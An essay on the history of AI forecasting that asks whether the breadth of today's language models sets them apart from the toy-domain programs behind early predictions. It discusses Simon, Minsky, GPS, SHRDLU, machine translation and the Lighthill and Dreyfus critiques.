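# Whether the breadth of today's AI sets it apart from the toy successes that misled early forecasters

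## The early forecasts and the claim that today's AI is different

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. The field dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Almost from the start, its researchers have tried to predict when it would reach human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do. (Some writers use AGI or HLMI for much the same thing.) Several of the founders expected it within a few decades. They were wrong, and anyone who now forecasts human-level AI soon has to explain why this time should be different.

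The usual explanation for the mistaken early forecasts is that the founders based them on successes in toy domains. A toy domain is a small, simplified setting, such as a board game or a table of blocks, in which a programmer can list everything relevant in advance. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) described what he thought was the simplest one anybody had seriously discussed. It contains a blind robot hand, a few objects and two places, "here" and "there". The hand can pick up objects, let go of them and move between the two places. Its task is to get something red to "there".

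Today's forecasts start from language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable weights instead of hand-written rules. Engineers train them first to predict text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. The same model can summarise a contract, repair a computer program and attempt a proof. Many people think this range is a good reason to trust forecasts more than they would have in 1960. Others think it is less impressive than it looks, because the models are uneven and unreliable.

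### What the forecasters wrote

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, gave the banquet address at a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had developed it with Allen Newell, and it was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, if the rules let it compete, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements".

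Simon then told the audience that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This is an undated forecast of human-level AI. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, infers from the accompanying ten-year predictions that Simon was expressing optimism about the next few decades, which seems fair.

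Simon acknowledged how little evidence he had. In the talk, long extracts of which are reprinted on the blog Conversable Economist, he warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". One had learned to tell a written O from an A, another found proofs of mathematical theorems, and another designed small electric motors. One played decent checkers, several could play rudimentary chess, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music.

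The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once. Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor---Reply* (1958) addressed, one by one, the charges that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. The chess prediction missed its deadline by thirty years, since IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. Simon never recanted. In his emails with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again in the same position.

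In 1961 Marvin Minsky of MIT said only that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within the lifetime of people then living. By 1967 he was more confident. He wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the most numerical forecasts. In 1959 he guessed twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. This guess assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that the twentieth century would see an ultraintelligent machine, one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. By 1970 he was writing "c. 1994 ± 10".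 His predicted date was sixteen years away in 1962 and twenty-four years away in 1970.

All of these forecasts come from people who chose to publish one. Most early papers don't discuss the pace of progress, as Muehlhauser points out, and the doubters may have had less reason to write anything down, though some put their doubts on record. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future". At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy, another of the field's founders, told John Pierce of Bell Labs that Pierce's picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered some bets about what computers would eventually be able to do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long.

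Muehlhauser tried to work out which side he would have taken. He thinks he might well have believed the optimists if he had studied the question for fewer than fifteen hours, mostly with them, but would probably have ended up near Shannon and Pierce after more than forty. He admits that hindsight makes this hard to know. If he is right, people who looked into the question at the time could have found the evidence against the short forecasts.

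The nearest thing to a field-wide view is a 1972 poll, reported by Michie, of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. It asked when a computing system would show intelligence at adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected it in twenty years or less, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later than that (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding).

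Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, took Michie's poll as evidence against the story that AI's pioneers were wildly hopeful. The median answer was fifty years, longer than in almost every survey since. The poll is also large compared with the rest of the early record, because the main collection of published predictions has only eleven others from before 1980. But AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie gave hardly any detail about the method, and Grace suspects that the form had only about five options, so some people who meant thirty-five years may have ticked fifty. Michie himself called the results "subjective opinion". By 1972 the respondents had also watched the field struggle for fifteen years, and nobody knows what they would have answered in 1960.

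In hindsight, the poll wasn't very sober either. When Grace wrote, almost three quarters of the respondents could still have been right. But about 59% had predicted human-level AI within fifty years of 1972, and by 2022 they had turned out to be too optimistic.

### Two quotations to handle with care

Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, a damaging British review of the field. He thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. He also found that two of the most quoted forecasts from the peak years are weaker evidence than they look.

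In a 1960 passage about jobs, Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He went on to argue that people would keep the work in which machines had the smallest advantage: manual work in rough surroundings, some problem solving that follows no set procedure, and services that depend on meeting someone face to face. Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear Simon meant human-level AI. The context may soften the claim less than that suggests. Comparative advantage is about who does which job most cheaply, so people could keep some jobs even if machines were technically capable of all of them, as Simon predicted.

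In the passage, Simon predicted that machines would match human work within two decades. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, misreports this as a prediction of superhuman general intelligence within one decade.

The other, worse quotation comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years". Other researchers supposedly thought this a little hopeful and asked for fifteen. Minsky denied making the prediction and wrote a long rebuttal.

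A denial from the person embarrassed is weak evidence by itself, but the article's errors also give reason to doubt the quotation. It misspells the name of the robot (it was Shakey) and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach writes that the robot, with the right equipment, was ready to roam the Moon for months without instructions, when according to the historian Daniel Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor. Darrach opens with an eyewitness account of the robot at work, but Bert Raphael, one of the scientists who ran the project, said that the laboratory never demonstrated anything for Darrach. The quotation is too unreliable to support an argument about early AI in either direction.

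*American Heritage* (2001) contains another such error. It reports that Minsky added in 1967 that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". In the *Life* article, the remark about pets includes no timeframe and is about what might happen if computers ever got control.

Exaggerations aside, a few of the most prominent people in the field did predict in print that human-level AI would arrive within about a generation, and their error still needs explaining.

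### From chess to everything else

Chess is a good part of the reason they expected it. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, recalled that young researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had faith that getting to the essence of great chess playing would mean reaching "the core of human intellectual behavior". Researchers later called chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, explains that they meant a simple and familiar system could yield knowledge about more complex ones.

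The early forecasters reasoned roughly that playing chess well takes thought, and that the same principles lie behind good chess and all other intelligent behaviour. Since programs had begun to play chess, they expected the rest of intelligence to follow as researchers applied those principles to harder problems on bigger machines.

The early forecasts depended almost entirely on the idea that intelligence has one set of principles, and that chess would reveal them. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus traced the field's confidence to a few early successes and a belief that intelligent activities "differ only in their degree of complexity". If that belief is true, even a weak chess program is a small step toward every other intelligent activity, but if it is false, improving the program may lead only to better chess, which is what happened. McCarthy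 later concluded that chess "requires certain intellectual mechanisms and not others", as quoted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*.

Michie explained why people are so bad at judging which tasks are hard. Everyone is a grandmaster at finding their way about and using their hands, he wrote, but these skills feel simple because people have forgotten the years of practice. Apollo's onboard computer could get the spacecraft to the Moon and back because a few equations described everything it had to deal with. Going down to the tobacconist and back is much harder, because the stairs may be blocked, the front door may be locked, or it may be raining.

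### The argument from breadth, and the rejoinder

The claim that today is different says, in effect, that the leap from chess to everything is no longer necessary, because the machines already do a great many things. Put as an argument, it runs:

1. The forecasters of 1957 to 1972 reasoned from programs that each did one thing, usually in a toy domain.
2. Their forecasts failed because the methods in those programs did not extend to the rest of intellectual work.
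3. A current language model does many unrelated kinds of intellectual work well, and nobody has to rebuild it for each kind.
4. Methods that already work across many unrelated fields are much less likely to stop at the edge of one.
5. Therefore forecasts of human-level AI that rest on current models deserve more trust than the forecasts of 1957 to 1972 did.

The conclusion is only a comparison. Someone could accept all of it and still think human-level AI is fifty years away.

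Breadth here has to mean the range of unrelated tasks that one unchanged system does well. If it meant the range of tasks covered by the whole field, the argument would have applied equally to the AI of 1957. Simon's list that evening included theorems, checkers, music, electric motors and the alphabet, but every program in the field was narrow, and the one that played checkers could not have designed a motor. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, later described AI as advancing largely by "tackling one task after another", with game playing, theorem proving and medical diagnosis as separate strands.

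The fourth premise gets some support from what language demands. *Computation, Chess, and Language in Artificial Intelligence* contrasts chess, which is finite and governed by fixed rules, with natural language, whose rules are open-ended and whose aims are diffuse. Michie borrowed an example from Terry Winograd, who had written a well-known language program. City councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution. Readers know at once who "they" are in each case, and they know it from their general knowledge of politics. No programmer can list in advance everything that such sentences call on. A machine that copes with them in general has left the toy domain, at least in this respect. (A machine that copes with this particular pair may just have seen it before. It has become a famous test.)

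That parenthesis is where the other side comes in. Much of the evidence for the third premise comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, and critics doubt that a high score on a benchmark means what it would mean for a person. *Communications of the ACM* carried an early version of the complaint. Its columnist argued that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot of 2022, seemed to reason in examinations because the classic problems were all over its training data. That model is long out of date, so the complaint needs newer evidence, but its structure has not changed much:

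1. Doing well on many kinds of task shows general ability only if the performance holds up on similar tasks that people find no harder, and holds up again on the next attempt.
2. Current models do very well on some tasks and badly on others that people find no harder. The usual name for this is jaggedness.
3. Current models also fail, some of the time, at tasks they have done correctly before.
4. So their breadth may consist of many skills that engineers trained separately, along with familiarity with the tests, and may have large gaps in it.
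5. Therefore breadth alone does not show that today's forecasts rest on better evidence than the old ones did.

The two sides largely agree about the history. They disagree about whether the third premise of the argument from breadth is true in the sense the argument needs, and about how much would follow if it were. The rejoinder is weak where it moves from "uneven" to "perhaps not general", because people are uneven too. A system also has to be fairly broad before anyone can call it jagged, whereas a checkers program has only one ability. The argument from breadth is weak where it treats narrowness as the only reason the old forecasts failed. Simon, Minsky and Good also had no good way to tell how much work remained, and a broader machine does not by itself solve that problem.

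The ways the early programs failed suggest six questions to ask about any machine that impresses people, whether it is a program from the 1960s or a current language model. The questions are hard to understand without knowing roughly what the early programs were doing when they proved a theorem or moved a block.

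## How the programs of the 1950s to 1970s worked and where they stopped

Most of the famous early programs worked by search. A programmer wrote down a starting position, a goal and the legal steps, such as rules of logic in a proof or moves in a game, and the program tried sequences of steps until one reached the goal. Newell and Simon (1976) still treated search as central to intelligence in their Turing lecture, twenty years after their first program.

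Search is difficult because the number of possibilities grows very fast as a problem gets larger. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion, and it is easiest to see with blocks.

### Counting blocks

Suppose some labelled blocks stand on a table. Each block sits either on the table or on one other block, and a tower's position on the table doesn't matter. Three blocks can stand in 13 ways: 6 with all three in one tower, 6 with a tower of two beside a single block, and 1 with all three on the table.

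The same counting works for any number of blocks, n. Line the blocks up in any of n! orders (n! means n × (n−1) × ... × 1). Cut the line into k towers, which means choosing k−1 of the n−1 gaps between blocks, and there are C(n−1, k−1) ways to do that. The order of the towers makes no difference, so divide by k!. Then add up the results for every possible k:

number of arrangements = sum over k from 1 to n of (n!/k!) × C(n−1, k−1)

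Suppose the task is to turn one arrangement into another by moving one block at a time. A program that searches blindly may have to look at a large share of the possible arrangements. But a program can avoid the search by following a simple rule. It puts every block on the table, then builds the target towers from the bottom up. Each block moves at most twice, once down and once up.

| Blocks | Arrangements | Time to look at them all, at a million a second | Most moves the rule can take |
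|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | under a second | 6 |
| 5 | 501 | under a second | 10 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | about a minute | 20 |
| 20 | about 3.3 × 10^20 | about ten million years | 40 |

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that cuts down a search without guaranteeing the best answer. The table rule is an unusually good one because it always gives a solution, though not always the shortest.

Moving every block to the table and then rebuilding works because the table has room for all the blocks, any uncovered block can move, and every move can be undone. The method is useless almost everywhere else. A chess player can't take all the pieces off the board and put them back where they would be most useful, and a translator has nothing that corresponds to the table.

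A program can rearrange twenty blocks because a programmer noticed something about tables and wrote it into the code. The program itself cannot notice anything similar about a different problem, though an audience watching it might conclude that it can handle problems with 10^20 possibilities. Most of the early programs relied on this kind of help, but it was rarely so easy to spot.

### Proving theorems

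Newell and Simon's first program, written with the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw, was the Logic Theorist. They gave it theorems to prove from an early chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The chapter covers propositional logic, which deals only with whole statements, such as p and q, combined using words like "not", "or" and "implies".

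The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. It first looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that would become the target when other expressions replaced its letters. One target was "if p implies not-p, then not-p". Replacing p with not-p in the axiom "if p or p, then p" gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" can be rewritten as "p implies not-p", which completes the proof.

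When substitution failed, the program looked for a different problem whose solution would prove the original theorem. To prove B, it could find a known theorem "A implies B" and try to prove A. To prove "A implies C", it could find a known theorem "A implies B" and try to prove "B implies C". Each new problem could lead to several more, which is why Newell, Shaw and Simon presented *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) as a study of heuristics.

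The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems, and its proof of theorem 2.85 was new and better than the one its inventors expected. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* is much too generous in saying this showed that the program could prove theorems as well as a talented mathematician. Theorem 2.85 contains three letters, so anyone can check it by trying the eight combinations of true and false. Finding a proof from the axioms is harder, but mathematicians spend most of their time on questions for which no such check exists.

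Propositional logic also has no way to express "all" or "some", which nearly all mathematics needs. In 1965 the logician J. A. Robinson published a method called resolution that covers both and has a single rule: from "A or B" and "not-A or C", conclude "B or C". A resolution prover adds the denial of the statement to be proved to its list of facts, then keeps combining statements until it reaches a contradiction. Suppose the facts are that everything on the table is within reach and that block 7 is on the table. To prove that block 7 is within reach, the prover adds "block 7 is not within reach". Combined with the first fact, this gives "block 7 is not on the table", which contradicts the second.

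Resolution looked like a route to general intelligence because an exhaustive resolution search will eventually find a proof of any conclusion that follows from the facts, whatever the facts are about. It seemed that people would only have to write down what they knew about a subject, and the same prover would do the reasoning.

Finding a proof could take a very long time because there were so many combinations to try. A hundred statements make 4,950 pairs, and every new conclusion joins the list and can combine with all the others. Adding facts made the provers slower, even when the facts had nothing to do with the question. This is a serious defect in a method that is supposed to become more general as people add facts. If the conclusion doesn't follow from the statements, the search may never stop.

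### Checkers and chess

A chess player usually has about thirty legal moves. Looking one move ahead for each side means considering about 900 positions, and looking two moves ahead for each side means about 810,000. No machine can follow every line to the end of the game. Claude Shannon therefore proposed in 1950 that a program stop after a few moves and score the positions it reached.

A hand-made formula called the evaluation function scores the positions. Shannon's example gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracted half a point for each badly placed pawn and added a tenth of a point for each available move. The program then works backwards from the scores, assuming that each side always picks its best move.

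Alex Bernstein's program, which ran on an IBM computer in 1957, cut the search down further. It went through a list of hand-written questions, such as whether the king was in check and whether a capture would gain material, and used them to pick seven plausible moves in each position. Following seven moves at each turn, for two turns a side, gives 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 final positions instead of 810,000. But the program still took about eight minutes a move, and it never considered a good move outside those seven.

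Arthur Samuel's checkers program, also at IBM, adjusted its own evaluation function. When the score it gave a position differed from the score it got by searching a few moves ahead, it changed the weights of features such as an advantage in pieces or control of the centre. Samuel reported in 1959 that after eight to ten hours of play the program could learn to play better than he did. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong player whom the publicity described as a master. In 1966 it played the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight games.

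Of the early programs, Samuel's checkers program has perhaps the best claim to have worked something out for itself. But Samuel had written the list of features, and the program could only choose among them and weight them. The weights it learned were of no use outside checkers. The learning method was more general, and later researchers used a similar one for backgammon, though someone still had to program the new game.

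Chess programs improved for decades, mostly because faster machines let them search more positions. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov, and its evaluation function was useful only for chess.

### The General Problem Solver

Starting in 1957, Newell, Shaw and Simon developed the General Problem Solver (GPS) to try to separate the method of solving problems from the subject matter. According to the University of Texas' *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, it was meant to solve problems in a new area once it had knowledge about that area. People had to supply the possible states, the operators that change one state into another, and a table showing which operators might reduce which differences between states.

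GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked in a table for an operator that might reduce it. If the operator couldn't be applied to the current state, GPS set a new goal of changing the state so that it could.

*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces part of a run on a logic problem. GPS had to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The two halves were in the wrong order, so it swapped them. The left half was then "not-P implies Q" but needed to be "Q or P". GPS tried a rule that changes one connective into another, but this rule doesn't apply to "implies". Making it apply looked no easier than the existing problem, so GPS dropped the rule. Another rule turned "not-P implies Q" into "P or Q", and swapping P and Q completed the run, which took sixteen goals.

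George Ernst and Newell tested how general the program was in a 1969 book, *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*. They gave it eleven kinds of task:

- missionaries and cannibals crossing a river
- a father and two sons crossing a river
- the Tower of Hanoi
- a monkey trying to reach some bananas
- measuring water with jugs
- turning over three coins
- the bridges of Königsberg, a puzzle with no solution
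- symbolic integration
- proofs in logic
- parsing sentences
- completing series of letters

The General Problem Solver (GPS) is evidence that not all the old programs were narrow. It used the same method for solving integrals, parsing sentences and working out river-crossing puzzles, a range that a checkers program did not have.

But Ernst and Newell had to do a lot of work on each task before GPS could start. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player must move a pile of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Ten discs take at least 1,023 moves. Ernst and Newell told GPS to treat the larger discs as the more important differences, so it first works out how to move the largest misplaced disc, then how to move whatever is in the way, and so on down the pile. It hardly needs to search, because somebody who understood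 the puzzle had already worked out which differences mattered most.

Generality and power were also in tension. Ernst and Newell extended GPS to accept more kinds of description, but the looser the description, the less the program's methods could do with it. The tasks were all small by human standards. On larger problems the combinatorial explosion returned, and GPS never moved on to practical work.

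### Machine translation

Machine translation researchers worked especially hard to widen an early success. On 7 January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English. It had a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules, which handled tasks such as swapping two words or choosing between two English equivalents by looking at the neighbouring word. The organisers had picked the sentences to suit the program. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that machine translation in important fields might be a reality within three to five years.

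The American government funded much research over the next decade. Most of it assumed that a program could translate by looking up each word in a dictionary and then rearranging the results according to the grammar of the other language. Terry Winograd, who came to the problem later as a student at MIT, wrote in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971) that every project hit the same obstacle: the computer "didn't know what it was talking about".

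*Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Winograd, 1974) compares "The fish was bought by the cook" with "The fish was bought by the river". They have the same form, but a Japanese translation has to treat the cook as the buyer and the river as a place. A translator gets this right by knowing that rivers don't buy fish. The organisers of a demonstration can leave such sentences out, but a program that translates scientific articles has to handle whatever the scientists wrote. A bigger dictionary doesn't solve the problem, since a program can have good entries for "fish", "buy" and "river" and still make the mistake.

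In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. It saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. Its chairman was John Pierce, the Bell Labs engineer who had told McCarthy five years earlier that he was not at all converted. Most of the American funding soon ended. Critics called the committee short-sighted, and it did judge translation largely as a service that the government might buy. But after more than ten years' work, people still had to correct the output heavily before anyone could rely on it.

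Translation programs could do well when the subject was narrow enough. From 1977, the Canadian program Météo translated weather forecasts from English into French. Forecasts have a small vocabulary, and their sentences are much alike.

### SHRDLU

Winograd concluded that a program can't handle language properly unless it knows about the subject. Some programs of the 1960s had got surprisingly far without knowing much about their subjects. Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT solved algebra problems stated in English by turning phrases into variables. One problem asked how many customers Tom gets, if the number is twice the square of 20% of his 45 advertisements. STUDENT treated "the number of customers Tom gets" as a single label. If a later sentence asked how many people buy things from Tom, STUDENT couldn't tell that it referred to the same number.

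Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by rearranging whatever the user typed. It responded to "I am therefore I think" by asking how long the user had been "therefore you think".

A program that could translate a newspaper would need all the knowledge that people bring to reading one. Winograd avoided this by choosing "a tiny bit of the world" and giving the computer detailed knowledge of it. Researchers around 1970 built such toy domains, which they called micro-worlds, to study language, vision or planning. Winograd's contained a table, a box, some toy blocks and pyramids, and a robot hand, all of which existed only as a drawing on a screen. His program, SHRDLU, took typed commands and questions about the scene in a vocabulary of about 200 words.

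The first command in Winograd's sample dialogue is "Pick up a big red block". The parser, which works out the grammar, begins with the first word. "Pick" is a verb, so this may be a command. The dictionary marks "pick" as a verb that can go with a word like "up", and "up" comes next, so the parser checks "pick up" and finds that it has a meaning of its own and needs an object. The word "a" begins a noun phrase. The parser accepts "big" and "red" as adjectives and "block" as a noun, and checks that "a" and "block" are both singular. The sentence ends there with nothing missing.

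Other procedures interpret the command as a request for something that is a block, is red and is big. Because the command uses "a" rather than "the", the program leaves the choice of block to the procedure for picking things up. It passes the description to that procedure, which can choose whichever matching block is easiest to reach.

Winograd wrote this part in PLANNER, a language designed by Carl Hewitt. A resolution prover applies one general method to a list of facts, but in PLANNER a piece of knowledge can be a small program that determines the next step, so the programmer can steer the search.

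To grasp the red block, the program checks that the hand is empty and can lift the block. Then it checks the top of the block and finds a green block there. The procedure for getting rid of objects tries the table first, and another procedure finds a free space on it. The hand has to grasp the green block to move it, so the grasping procedure starts again for that block. If any step fails, PLANNER goes back and tries something else. The hand moves only when the whole plan is ready. It puts the green block on the table and picks up the red one, and the program types "OK".

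SHRDLU also kept a record of its goals, so it could explain its actions. In the dialogue, the user keeps asking why it did something, and each answer gives a higher goal, from clearing a cube to building a stack. When no higher goal remains, it answers "because you asked me to".

Some of SHRDLU's abilities were very impressive. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two possible meanings, and the program chose the right one by checking which made sense in the scene. When the user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, SHRDLU could build one. These abilities came from combining grammar, meaning and reasoning, as Winograd had set out to do.

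They also depended on a complete model of the table, which gave the program the exact size, shape, colour and position of every object from the start. Objects never rotated, and the hand picked them up like a magnet. Each object rested on whatever was directly under its centre, so the program couldn't represent even a simple bridge of one block lying across two others. These simplifications were reasonable for a study of language, but they removed most of what makes real objects hard to deal with.

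SHRDLU had odd gaps even within its tabletop world. When the user asked whether a pyramid could support a pyramid, it looked for an example in the scene, found none, and could not answer. It then tried to stack two pyramids and failed. The limits on stacking were in its own procedures, but it had no way to examine them.

Winograd hoped to extend SHRDLU to other subjects. In 1971 he wrote that the language part didn't depend on any special subject and had already been adapted to other uses. A small change to the grammar took a line or two of code, and a larger one might take a dozen additions. But the grammar was the easiest part to carry over. By his figures, SHRDLU's general knowledge of English took up 22,500 machine words of memory, and its knowledge of the blocks, including the dictionary, took up another 16,500. Somebody would have to rewrite most of that second part for each new subject,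 and few subjects are as simple as toy blocks on a table.

It was also unclear how to connect one subject with another. Winograd thought that people relate a new sentence to what they already know, and may change how they think as a result. SHRDLU could accept a few simple kinds of statement, but he warned that researchers needed to understand better how to organise knowledge before they told a program very much. By 1974 he was sketching a new way to represent knowledge, and he told an audience in Tokyo that he would now do many things in SHRDLU very differently.

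Winograd later judged SHRDLU more harshly. In 1971 he had wanted its grammar to handle any reasonable sentence within its vocabulary, even from someone who knew nothing about the system. In a 1991 interview he recalled working through the famous dialogue line by line. He said the program would probably handle a question close to one in the dialogue, but he had never tried to make it good enough for other people to use. The pressure at the time was to produce something that worked in a demonstration.

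## Six questions that separate a toy success from a general one

People were already arguing in the 1960s about why the early programs had not gone further. Critics blamed several things, and researchers had answers to most of the criticisms.

### Who put the knowledge in

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was getting more and more requests to fund AI research. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who worked on fluids and had no background in AI, for an outsider's view. He spent two months on the survey and finished in July 1972. The Council published it with four replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

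Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only when their authors had built in detailed human knowledge of one subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. He thought it did well because its authors had studied that one problem so carefully. The chess programs of 1972 played like an English county club player, and they judged positions with a formula that people had built from their own experience of the game. "The intelligence contribution is human", he wrote. The computer added speed and reliability. He found the record fairly encouraging for specialised programs and "wholly discouraging" for general-purpose ones.

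Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that it didn't matter who supplied the heuristics, because a good heuristic expresses a deep understanding of a subject and it is worth learning how to put such understanding into a program. This is a fair defence of the research, but if somebody has to supply the understanding for every new subject, a forecaster can infer very little from success in chemistry about how soon a program will be able to practise law. Sutherland also conceded that nobody could yet see how to make a program create its own heuristics.

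Some researchers told Lighthill that they would have shared his pessimism before they read Winograd's thesis on SHRDLU. Lighthill admired the thesis too and added a postscript about it, but he pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about blocks on a table. In a much wider world, he wrote, the same methods would be "opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion". A wider world also contains many more sentences like the one about the councilmen and the demonstration, such as Winograd's (1973) example in which two friends hope to treat some girls to a film, but "they" have no money.

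Sutherland called Lighthill's pessimism about large stores of knowledge "almost an act of faith", because nobody could know in advance how far researchers could extend good heuristics. He was right about that in 1972, but nobody managed to extend SHRDLU's method very far.

In a separate reply to Lighthill, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy objected that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally means a device for reducing it. He was right about the history, but people can know about a problem for twenty years without solving it. McCarthy also admitted that some of his colleagues had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

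McCarthy also corrected Lighthill on chess. Programs usually blundered because they had never examined the right line of play, and less often because they had misjudged the position at the end of one. Lighthill's conclusion still holds, because people also wrote the rules for choosing which lines to examine.

McCarthy's best point was about general programs. Every now and then, he wrote, somebody invents a scheme that is supposed to handle any problem once people give it the relevant knowledge. His examples included GPS and PLANNER, the language behind SHRDLU. Both had led people to publish wrong predictions of when computers would reach certain levels. He wished the inventors would be more guarded, but he expected more such schemes and thought that "most likely, one of them will eventually prove adequate". Several false claims of generality are a good reason to examine the next one closely,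 but they don't show that it is false.

There are reasons to be wary of Lighthill. Donald Michie complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers without asking any of them for their opinions. Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that the Council had strongly indicated to Lighthill what it expected him to find. He was also too confident in places. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach", but post offices were sorting handwritten envelopes by machine before the century ended. But we don't need to trust him about where the knowledge came from, because anyone can check that claim by looking at how the programs worked.

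### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Hubert Dreyfus had noticed a different pattern in 1965. In game playing, problem solving and translation, an early, dramatic success led to great optimism, and then progress slowed. One of Dreyfus's examples was Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would now dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but by 1963 they were still not doing so.

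Two other researchers had defined progress as movement toward the ultimate goal. Dreyfus remarked that by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had explained how such a mistake arises in translation. Researchers had quickly solved a large number of easy problems, so it was natural to think that only a few remained, but those few were very hard. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) credits Bar-Hillel with naming the "first step fallacy", the belief that an early success is the first step on a path that leads all the way to the goal.

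Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He denied that the field had stagnated and said that Dreyfus had no way of measuring whether it had. He accused Dreyfus of deciding that a problem was unsolvable whenever one particular algorithm failed to solve it. He also mentioned, with some relish, that a program had recently beaten Dreyfus at chess. Papert asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed where the "puny machines" of the first decade had failed.

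Papert was right about chess, where much faster machines running broadly similar methods did eventually beat everybody. He was not right about translation, because a faster computer with a dictionary and a grammar still lacks everyday knowledge, such as the fact that rivers don't buy fish. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's opponents before he read the 1965 paper, but came to think that its criticisms of the methods of the time were largely correct. Dreyfus became more careful about what those criticisms proved. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he wrote that the attempt to produce general intelligence from rules and facts had failed, but that this did not make it impossible.

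Pointing out the first step fallacy can't settle an argument by itself, because every successful effort had a first step too. The Wright brothers' first flight covered about 37 metres, but unlike someone climbing a tree to reach the moon, people could go much further by improving the same machine. So the useful test of an early success is to try the method on a larger or less familiar version of the task and see whether it still works.

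### Names and appearances

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that he thought his colleagues were fooling themselves with words. His main example, quoted in levon003's *wishful mnemonics* (2023), is a researcher who calls the central loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assumes what needs to be shown. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anybody could still be convinced that it understood something. He also thought the General Problem Solver should have had a duller name, and suggested "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

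Impressive descriptions can mislead experts just as easily. W. Ross Ashby, a leading figure in the field, praised Gelernter's program for finding a new proof of the *pons asinorum*, the theorem that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal. He said the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed the proof, but Dreyfus looked it up and found that Pappus had known it in about AD 300.

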